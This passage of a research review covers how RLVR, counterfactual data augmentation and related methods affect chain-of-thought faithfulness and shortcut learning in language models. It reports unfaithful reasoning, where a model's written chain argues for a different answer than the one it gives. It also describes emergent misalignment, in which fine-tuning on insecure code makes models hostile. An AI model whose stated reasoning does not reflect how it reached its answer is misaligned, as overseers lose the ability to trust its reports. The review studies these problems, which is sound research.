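| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | (3.8%) → (0%) |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → (1.9%) |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |

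All three new causal chains appeared because the arrow from the instruction disappeared. GRPO therefore made the model harder to mislead with a wrong suggestion on four of the tasks, but easier to mislead in arithmetic. The arrow from the chain of thought was there before training on every task and became slightly weaker on average, so GRPO did not make the model rely more on its reasoning.

One of the three new chains is also weak evidence. On LogiQA, the suggestion's effect fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, which happened to make it non-significant. Halfway through training, the effect was 6.8% and the suggestion's arrow was present. At the checkpoint after the first 200 steps, neither arrow was significant, so the graph was isolation.

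The researchers ran the same training on the base version of the model, without instruction tuning, and both effects improved. After 2,000 steps, the average effect of corrupting the chain had risen from 41% to 65%, and the average effect of a wrong suggestion had fallen from 56% to 15%. Most of the gain for the chain came from arithmetic. Before this training, the base model lost 5% of its accuracy on addition when its chain was wrong and 95% when the suggestion was wrong, so it was mostly copying the suggestion. But the number of causal chains rose only from zero to two, because many of the remaining effects, though much smaller, were still significant. By that count, this run did worse than the other one, although it changed the model far more.

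The Qwen developers' own instruct version started at 61% and 7.5%. Their instruction tuning seems to have improved the effect of the chain about as much as 2,000 steps of GRPO on the base model, and to have reduced the effect of suggestions more. For Mistral, SFT made both effects worse. Fine-tuning therefore has no fixed effect on the graph, and a causal method that starts from a base model can gain a lot from ordinary instruction tuning alone.

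*Correlation or Causation* explains the gains from RLVR by a loss of interest in irrelevant features. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two useless facts to each MATH-500 problem, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that involves neither letter. They computed the share of accuracy that the model lost:

gap = (accuracy on the originals − accuracy with useless facts) / (accuracy on the originals)

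For the instruct version, the gap fell from 39% to about 17% during GRPO. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can weaken a shortcut without specifically targeting it, at least on the kind of problem used in training. In a separate comparison on identical mathematics data, a distilled 3B model outscored one trained with GRPO when tested on the original problems, but scored lower when irrelevant facts were added to them.

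The link between this gap and the causal graph is less secure. The paper reports a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065) between the change in the number of causal chains and the change in the gap. There were only six trained checkpoints, three from each run, but the p-value fits eight points. This suggests that the sample includes the two starting models, whose changes are zero by definition. With six points, the same correlation would give p of about 0.14. The six checkpoints are also not independent, because each checkpoint in a run continues from the one before.

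### Puzzles that the model can solve without reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same algorithm, but judged RLVR much less favourably. They took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check, and trained a separate copy of the model on 20,000 examples of each task. They then measured two properties of the copies' reasoning chains.

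Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) asks how much the model's confidence in its answer depends on how much of the chain it has read. For a chain of T tokens, let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer when it has to answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole chain. Then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or any other. With H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), the divergence is

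JS(p, q) = H((p+q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is certain and the other zero.

Suppose the model writes a chain of four tokens for the stamps problem, and gives 28 a probability of 0.05 after each of the first three and 0.99 after the last. Each of the first three terms is 0.815 and the last is 0, so CIR is 0.61. If the model had given 28 a high probability from the first token, with values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99, CIR would be only 0.008.

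Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) asks whether someone else could get the answer from the chain alone. The researchers delete the answer from the chain wherever it appears and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without:

SR = 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

A chain that reads "20 + 8 =" scores 1 because the second model can finish the sum without seeing the question, while "Add the two amounts" scores 0. SR does not measure whether the first model used the chain, so a clear explanation of an answer the first model had already chosen would also score 1.

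After RLVR, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that the model would have given nearly the same answer at any point in the chain. Scores that began high tended to stay high. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model's chain shrank to "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from the template in its instructions.

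This is probably because these tasks do not need a chain. To check, Yu and colleagues trained more copies in the same way but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that did not. Where at least one score had stayed higher, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. When a chain does not improve accuracy, outcome-only training does not reward the model for keeping it informative.

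The same training had the opposite effect on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. The 19 declines therefore don't show the effect of RLVR in general. They come from puzzles selected because the untrained model had some success on them but not too much, and many involve manipulating grids, letters or bits. On eight of the tasks with the lowest scores, a little SFT on good reasoning before RLVR, or an added reward for CIR or SR, prevented the decline.

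### Planted reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm from RLVR. It is a benchmark of 7,186 items in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and paper reviews. Its test records a model's normal output, then runs the same question again with a flawed argument inserted at the start of the model's thinking. OpenAI's o3 wrote these arguments, each of which supports a wrong answer. The test uses an item only if the model's own reasoning had supported something other than that wrong answer.

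An item counts as faithful if it passes three checks. First, the reasoning and answer in the normal output must agree. Second, the second output must be consistent from the planted argument to the answer, unless it explicitly identifies the flaw that caused the change in reasoning. Third, the new reasoning or the new answer must differ from the original.

In the stamps problem, the planted argument might conclude that Tom has 31 stamps. A model that continues from it and answers 31 passes, while one that answers 28 without comment fails because nothing in the text explains the switch. Most people would want a model to openly find the mistake and return to 28, but the formula also counts this as a failure, because neither the reasoning nor the answer has changed from the first run.

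For two families of 7B models, Han and colleagues compared versions that differ only in their later training. The figures are the percentage of items counted as faithful.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| RLVR only | 58.7 | not available |
| SFT, then RLVR | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding RLVR to the SFT version lowered faithfulness by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. The comparison is fair because the share of items that qualified for the test hardly changed. Applying RLVR directly to the MiMo base model barely changed faithfulness, although fewer items qualified afterwards (54%, down from 69%).

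Across the twelve models in the main study, the usual failure was inconsistency after the planted argument. Less often, the argument had no influence at all. This fits the reward, which a model receives in full if it recovers from a bad start and gives the right answer, whether or not it says where the earlier reasoning went wrong. RLVR may therefore lower the score partly by making models better at recovering. That is still a problem for anyone who reads the chain to learn where the answer came from, because the text argues for a different answer from the one the model gives. But it differs from the collapse that Yu and colleagues observed, where the chain had stopped contributing anything. The planted text also came from another model, and *Thought Branches* found that models often ignore sentences in their reasoning that they did not write.

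A possible remedy is to reward good reasoning steps as well as right answers, but a reward for steps can fail to favour outputs whose reasoning and answer are consistent. Han and colleagues applied one such reward from Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, to the outputs of four distilled models. It averaged 0.63 for consistent outputs and 0.67 for inconsistent ones.

### Model size and the need for a chain

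*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on a task where every intermediate step has one correct value. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the model has to track them through up to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's chain with a different one and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written chain, its later steps and its answer should follow from the replacement.

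Reliance rose steeply with model size. Among the Qwen3 models, those with 0.6 billion parameters followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and those with 14 billion followed it 97–100% of the time. Across all 25 models, reliance correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the model's written steps. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a model that cannot track the boxes cannot carry a false arrangement forward either. But even on problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit, larger models followed the edit more often.

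Post-training made little difference at 4 billion parameters and above, where the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 were within 0.03 of each other on those same problems. At 1.7 billion, the post-trained version followed the edit far more often (0.86 against 0.58), but it was also much better at the task. The larger base models already followed more than 93% of the edits, so this comparison could have revealed serious harm from post-training but hardly any benefit. It is also weak evidence about the effect of RLVR alone, because it covers everything the Qwen developers did after the first stage of training, and Xin ran the models with thinking mode off.

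Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models relied less on their chains of thought. The two findings are compatible if a model's reliance on its chain depends on whether it can solve the task without it. With four or more swaps, every competent model that had to answer directly was right about 4% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With only two swaps, direct accuracy rose with size, from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. As models grow, they should be able to solve more tasks without a chain, and Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall on those tasks.

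### How far the results conflict

The two studies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mostly agree about the arrow from chain to answer. In one, GRPO slightly lowered its average strength, and in the other, CIR fell on about half the tasks. The improvement reported in *Correlation or Causation* concerns suggested answers, which Yu and colleagues did not test. A model can improve on suggested answers while the arrow from chain to answer weakens, as would happen if it learned to solve the stamps problem without its chain.

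The standard a causal method should meet depends on what it claims to teach. RLVR without any causal term removed the effect of wrong suggestions on MATH-500 and more than halved the damage from useless facts. A method that claims to teach models to ignore such distractions should therefore beat an outcome-only run from the same starting model, not just the untrained model. The standard is lower for methods that aim to make answers depend on the chain of thought, because outcome rewards increase that dependence only under some conditions, chiefly when the model cannot get the answer otherwise.

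Differences between the starting models explain another part of the disagreement. The Qwen base model mostly copied suggestions in arithmetic, so almost any training that rewarded right answers would have improved its graph. The MiMo and Olmo models that lost faithfulness had already learned to write coherent reasoning through SFT, so they had more faithfulness to lose. The starting model cannot explain everything, since RLVR from the MiMo base model did not improve results on the *RFEval* test, but that test also requires a coherent account of the change, not only an effect on the answer.

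On competition mathematics, the results of the two Qwen studies still conflict. In one, corrupting the chain removed 90.2% of the model's accuracy on MATH-500 before GRPO and 72.9% after. In the other, CIR on the hardest MATH problems more than doubled after GRPO. The studies used problems of different difficulty and made different edits. A stronger model may be able to recompute corrupted numbers from the question, which would reduce the accuracy loss, but still need most of its chain to reach an answer, which would raise CIR. Neither study applied the other's test to its own checkpoints, so this explanation is a guess.

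## Does training on counterfactually edited text remove shortcuts?

Ordinary training sometimes weakens a shortcut, but developers don't choose which one. Editing the training text gives them more control. An edit can keep the label, such as changing the guess in the stamps problem, or change it, such as changing the numbers. In counterfactual data augmentation, someone usually makes the smallest edit that changes a text's label, then trains the model on both versions.

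Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, models that assign a text to one of a few categories.

### One film review, edited once

Suppose the training data include this negative review: "A horror film with a dull script. 3 stars out of 10." An editor writes a positive version: "A horror film with a gripping script. 8 stars out of 10." The words "horror" and "script" occur once with each label, so neither helps a model tell the two reviews apart. If horror films mostly get bad reviews, a model could use the genre as a shortcut, and editing every review in this way would remove that shortcut. The editor doesn't have to identify the shortcut first and only has to know what makes a review positive.

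Training on the pair leaves other correlations in place. A model can get both reviews right from the star rating alone, without learning what "dull" means. Editing can also create new correlations. If editors often turn praise into sarcasm by adding quotation marks, quotation marks become a sign of a negative review.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,440 IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label fit. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. About 1,700 of the resulting pairs of original and edited reviews became training data.

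The fair comparison is between training on 3,400 original reviews and training on 1,700 originals plus their edited versions, because the amount of data is the same. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a support vector machine (SVM), whose only input here is how often each word appears in a review, and of BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Test reviews | SVM, originals only | SVM, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
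|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| IMDb, edited | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

An SVM trained without edited reviews did little better than chance on them. Linear models of this kind had associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones, and the edits broke both associations. Adding edited reviews to the training data produced large gains on edited reviews, but partly because half of the augmented data was edited too. The texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence because nobody had edited them. Training with the edits raised accuracy on these texts by 2.4 to 5.8 percentage points and lowered it on the original reviews by less than two points.

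Kaushik and colleagues tested the strength of the shortcut by deleting the edited passages from the training reviews, leaving text that fitted either label. An SVM trained on this text still classified 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly, but BERT classified only 49.2%. The remaining words therefore carried a weak shortcut that BERT did not pick up in this test. BERT's gains on text from other sites may come more from training on pairs that contrast the decisive words than from losing a shortcut.

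The same team edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has a well-known shortcut, which is that a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. After training on 8,300 ordinary examples, a small network that saw only hypotheses labelled 60.2% of the test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%. When trained on the same amount of augmented data, the network scored 44.0%, because the augmented set repeats a hypothesis with different premises and different labels, so the hypothesis no longer determines the label.

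BERT took both the premise and the hypothesis as input. Replacing ordinary training examples with counterfactually augmented ones raised its accuracy on pairs with an edited premise from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

### Why the benefit can disappear

Those inference tests all used SNLI or edited versions of it. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested on MNLI, which poses the same task with text from ten other sources. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,300 augmented examples and, separately, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary ones. The augmented examples gave no better accuracy on MNLI than the ordinary samples, but they did better than the 1,700 unedited originals alone, so the edits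 had some value as extra data.

Part of the reason is that an edited text repeats most of the original's words. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of equal size. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no obvious reason to edit existing examples instead.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that models can learn to ignore causes of the label that editors leave unchanged, which is a more basic problem. Suppose the premise is that a woman's two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" produces a contradiction. If editors always change the verb, number words occur equally often with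 both labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the model learns to ignore the number even though it is a cause of the label.

In a linear model of this problem, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus random noise. An ideal edit moves all the causal features to their means for the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Least-squares training then gives the spurious features zero weight. But if an edit changes only some of the causal features, the unchanged ones also get zero weight.

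Let a be the share of the causal signal that the edits cover, measured by squared means, and let the causal and spurious signals be equally strong in the original data. We can compare each model with the ideal one on new data in which the spurious features are pure noise. The mean squared differences work out as

without edits: 1/6

with partial edits: 1/2 − a/(1 + a)

Full coverage (a = 1) removes the error, but edits that cover less than half of the signal do more harm than good. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, although their stated assumptions appear to give 0.5.

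Their experiments show the same effect in RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 examples. One set contained only ordinary SNLI pairs. Each of the others contained 700 pairs plus their edited versions, all made with a single type of edit. The table gives accuracy (%) on test pairs made with different types of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
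| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit helped on tests of that type and hurt on tests of other types. However, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, training on word replacements beat training on ordinary data for every type of edit. Including more types of edit in an SNLI training set of fixed size also raised accuracy on MNLI.

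More pretraining seems to reduce the benefit of counterfactual edits. On MNLI, the edits made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% with them, 59.7% without) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A well-pretrained model can probably learn from the many causal features in ordinary examples, and training on the edits teaches it to ignore some of them. If so, the early gains are a poor guide to how the edits would affect much larger current models.

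The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Most SNLI hypotheses that contain a word such as "not" are contradictions, and the share is even higher in the augmented data. On MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% with the augmented data. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness on a test set with "and false is not true" appended to every hypothesis. Training on the augmented data gave worse results there than training on only the 1,700 original examples.

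The film reviews may have given better results because a review offers more places to edit than a one-line hypothesis. When two workers edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter, so a collection of edited reviews may cover many causal features. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the sentiment experiments also used older models.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a follow-up from Kaushik's group, added noise to the passages that justify the label. If these passages carry the causal features, the noise should reduce accuracy on other sites. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell from 79.9% to 75.9%, but BERT's accuracy on Amazon rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. The evidence that people can pick out the words a model needs is therefore weaker for BERT than for the SVM.

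Language models can now write the edits, which removes most of the cost and can make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites that changed more of the review than necessary, and these beat human edits in some sentiment tests. In *CREST* (2023), machine-made edits amounting to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside dataset and helped more than human edits, but accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%.

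### Replacing events with letters

Large language models learn some shortcuts during pretraining. Suppose a question states that every tabby is a cat, gives further facts that imply cats are furry, and asks whether Wren the tabby is furry. The model can answer by following the steps or by recalling from pretraining that tabbies are furry.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) describes Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT), which removes familiar words from the training questions. In the intended causal graph, the events and the logical form both shape the question, but only the logical form determines the answer. GPT-4o-mini first replaces the events or entities in a question with placeholders. A program then assigns each placeholder a random capital letter, so "Every tabby is a cat" might become "Every Q is an F". The label stays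 the same because the edits change only content that is irrelevant to the answer. SFT then trains the model to answer the rewritten questions.

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of yes/no questions. PrOntoQA tests deduction, and CLadder tests formal causal inference. The training questions agreed with common sense. One shifted test set swapped events to make the facts implausible, and another used invented words. The table gives accuracy (%) for models trained to write out their reasoning.

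| Data and training | Common sense | Implausible | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, plain SFT | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, CAPT | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of data, plain SFT | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of data, CAPT | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| CLadder, 100 examples, plain SFT | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CLadder, 100 examples, CAPT | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
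| CLadder, 90% of data, plain SFT | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CLadder, 90% of data, CAPT | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, more ordinary training data hardly improved accuracy on implausible facts, while CAPT improved it by 19 points with the larger training set. With only 100 training examples, CAPT lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by 12 points, although Gui and Ji report that such losses stay within 3%. On CLadder, where plain SFT showed no reliance on plausibility, CAPT's advantage disappeared once there was enough training data.

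When Gui and Ji assigned letters in alphabetical order instead of at random, accuracy rose faster at first but ended up significantly lower. A fixed order lets the model associate a letter with a role in the argument, which is a new shortcut.

CAPT also rewrites the questions at test time. The fine-tuned model never sees "tabby", so its accuracy is not evidence that it has learned to ignore the word. It may still use the shortcut when questions are not rewritten. Testing the CAPT-trained model on the original questions would check this, but Gui and Ji report no such test. Their results support the whole system, including GPT-4o-mini, as a way of answering questions with unfamiliar content.

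### Questions that penalise matching by wording

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a test built from pairs of similarly worded questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong.

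A model might still learn to answer "no" to every question of a certain form. To prevent this, half of the pairs use events with a different causal structure, which reverses the answers. In one of these, typing practice improves typing speed, while the city's budget week affects neither. The benchmark has three parts, for common causes (confounders), causal chains and common effects (colliders), each with 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions.

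Wang and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the masked version, training starts with the full reasoning and gradually drops the earliest reasoning tokens from the loss. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
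| Reasoning, gradually masked | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

They attribute the low scores of answer-only training to matching by wording, but a model that consistently matched each question to its partner would score close to zero. A score of 52.4% suggests instead that the model learned almost nothing from the training answers.

The high scores may also reflect memorisation. The reasoning in the training data describes the causal structure of the events, for instance that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and the test asks about the same events. A model could answer by recalling the memorised structure, which takes more than matching words but does not require judging a new case. Testing on events that do not appear in the training data would show whether the model can also judge new cases.

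Wang and colleagues also put irrelevant text in front of the reasoning in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9.2 for the masked one. They interpret the smaller decrease as less reliance on surface meaning. A simpler explanation is that the masking schedule drops the earliest tokens first, so the masked model soon stops being trained to produce the irrelevant text.

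### Removing a shortcut nobody has named

All these methods require someone to decide which parts of a text matter. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) instead try to find the unwanted correlation in the model's weights, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics. In their account, the training examples combine the task of writing vulnerable code with a malicious persona, and fine-tuning teaches both.

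Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices alone and learns a small correction to each.
2. For each correction, find the strongest single pattern. This is a pair of unit vectors, v for what the matrix reads and u for what it writes.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again, removing that pattern from every gradient g:

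new gradient = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

The original weights keep whatever they already contained along this pattern. Training just cannot add to it, at least to a first approximation.

The strongest pattern will be the persona only if the persona pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, the task spreads over many directions, and the persona's push is much stronger than the task's. Let s be the strength of the persona's push, m the strength of the average task push, and r the number of directions the task covers. Apart from sampling error, the match between the pattern found and the true one is at least 1 − 2m/(s√r), where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is five times as strong as the average task push and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9.

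| Fine-tuning data and model | Side effect, ordinary → GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure code samples, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.0% → 0.0% misaligned | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| 7,049 chats with bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% → 0.5% misaligned | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| 3,407 Reddit finance texts, 70% right-leaning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.473 → 0.397 right-leaning | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

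The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. On insecure code, GRASP reached 86.2% after two passes through the data and 92.3% after three. The finance result is weaker than it looks because both kinds of fine-tuning made the model worse on both measures. Before any fine-tuning, it scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice and 0.336 for right-leaning answers.

Although the method works without labels, a person still has to judge whether the strongest pattern it finds is unwanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly fit their assumptions, but on a narrow task with a faint bias, the strongest pattern could come from the task itself rather than the bias.

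### What robust answers reveal about the route

A classifier that goes by genre alone cannot label both versions of the horror review correctly, so correct answers on both rule out that shortcut. But a model could recognise edited text and apply a separate rule to it. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones, which it did with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp make a separate rule unlikely as the whole explanation, though they don't show how the model did reach its answers.

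Similar activations alone do not show that two models reason in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared the last layer of their models at the end of the question, just before the answer begins. The masked model's activations were similar to those of the model trained on full reasoning (cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction) and very different from those of the answer-only model (0.09 to 0.14). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the masked model has internalised the reasoning. But the last layer at that position determines the next word, so two models about to write out reasoning should resemble each other there, and differ from one about to write "Yes" or "No", however each model reaches its answer.

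Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked the weights of the medical model. On average, the blocked pattern accounted for 0.72 of the size of an ordinary correction, but only 0.015 of the size of a correction made with GRASP. Training with GRASP therefore avoided that pattern almost entirely, but the model could still have learned the persona through another one. When they instead found the direction from labelled answers and blocked it during training on insecure code, misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. They attributed this to the model learning new directions for the same persona.

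## Does practice on causal and what-if questions carry over to new problems?

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text but not the task, so a model still labels reviews or sentence pairs. Other methods make causal reasoning the task. The model reads about a system, often including what happened in it, and has to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. Developers hope practice on such questions improves causal reasoning in general.

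### Three steps on a short program

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) ask such questions about short Python programs. This example is adapted from theirs. The model is given the code and the input x, but not the value of r, which the program draws at random.

```
r = a whole number from 2 to 8
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:  result = x + r
    else:      result = r * x
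else:
    result = r - x
```

Suppose the program returned 4 when x was 2. What would it have returned if x had been 20 and r the same? The answer takes the three steps of Pearl's method:

1. **Infer the hidden circumstances.** With x = 2 the program takes the last branch, so r − 2 = 4 and r = 6.
2. **Make the change.** Set x to 20 and keep r at 6.
3. **Recompute.** Now x is above 15 and r is not below 5, so the result is 6 × 20 = 120.

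If the question states that r is 6, the model can skip the first step and only has to run the program on a new input. Vashishtha and colleagues call this an interventional question and argue that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning contained only such questions.

The observed output does not always determine r, because the training programs return only a remainder and several values of r can give the same one. If the program above returned the remainder after division by 3, an output of 1 for x = 2 would fit both r = 3 and r = 6. The possible outputs for x = 20 would be 2 and 0, and the model would have to list both.

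*Executable Counterfactuals* (ICLR 2026) reports that the accuracy of strong 2025 models, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 25–40% from interventional to counterfactual questions. GPT-4o showed a similar gap on word problems, solving 93.1% when a particular quantity was stated and 68.6% when it was hidden.

Difficulty varies greatly with the type of program. o4-mini gave the complete list of answers for 90.2% of programs with long, nested if-statements, but for only 42.3% of programs with three hidden values. A counterfactual question also takes more work than its interventional version, because the model has to reason backwards through the program before running it forwards. So the gap between the two kinds of question need not reflect a special weakness in causal reasoning.

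A right answer also doesn't always require the first step. In one of the word problems, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. The solver is meant to work out that the fee is 50 cents. But every cost in this problem is per tray, so multiplying $353.88 by 11/6 gives the right answer, $648.78, without working out the fee. This shortcut fails on the problems with a flat fee.

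### Imitating a teacher or learning from one's own attempts

Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on programs with simple if-statements. In SFT, the models imitated reasoning written by a stronger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In RLVR, the models made their own attempts and earned a reward for a complete list of answers. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the list was completely correct.

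| Model | Simple if-statements | Longer, nested if-statements | Three hidden values | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (the teacher) | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |

RLVR carried over better than SFT to every new type of program. The models had practised only on code, but RLVR also improved their accuracy on the word problems at all three model sizes, while SFT lowered it. SFT did help all three models on programs with nested if-statements and on those with three hidden values, so the paper's summary that SFT reduces accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is too sweeping. RLVR more than doubled the 7B model's score on loops, but the model still got more than nine in ten of these questions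 wrong.

The researchers also had o4-mini mark the reasoning for its plan and for the accuracy of its calculations. The RLVR models got the highest marks for planning, and their remaining errors on the harder programs were mostly calculation errors. On unfamiliar programs, SFT models often tried every possible value of r, assumed an arbitrary one, or got lost in unnecessary case distinctions. Trying every value is a valid way to find r if the model keeps only the values that fit the observed output, but the marking scheme penalises it, so the planning marks partly measure style.

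SFT transferred better in a study where the model imitated its own correct solutions. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model writes structural causal models as programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the right answer to any causal question about the system it describes. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so a language model cannot answer from general knowledge. Qwen2.5-3B attempted questions about systems of two, then four, six and eight variables, and after each stage the researchers fine-tuned it on its correct solutions.

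The model's accuracy on new nonsense systems rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to the 44.7% that GPT-5.5 scored without this training. On medical systems, which the model had never practised on, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, still far below GPT-5.5's 60.9%. Accuracy also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language. Practice on code helped more there than practice on nonsense systems described in ordinary language, and combining the two helped most.

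RLVR also trains a model on its own attempts, so learning from solutions the model can already produce may help transfer more than reinforcement learning itself does. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works only if some of the model's own attempts succeed. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models complete descriptions of systems with ten yes/no variables and asked for probabilities, which had to be right to within 0.01. When they trained and tested on the same type of question, RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the 7B and 32B models on questions about observations and interventions. It did worse than SFT on counterfactual questions at every size, and on all types of question at 3B. These losses reflect poorly on RLVR because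 the SFT models had learned to answer directly, without reasoning.

Before training, the 3B models tried to calculate the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded. After RLVR, they often wrote down an answer without showing any calculation. On counterfactual questions, the researchers found no model of any size that tried to infer the hidden variables, and a hint explaining how to do so made little difference.

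### Scoring two answers together

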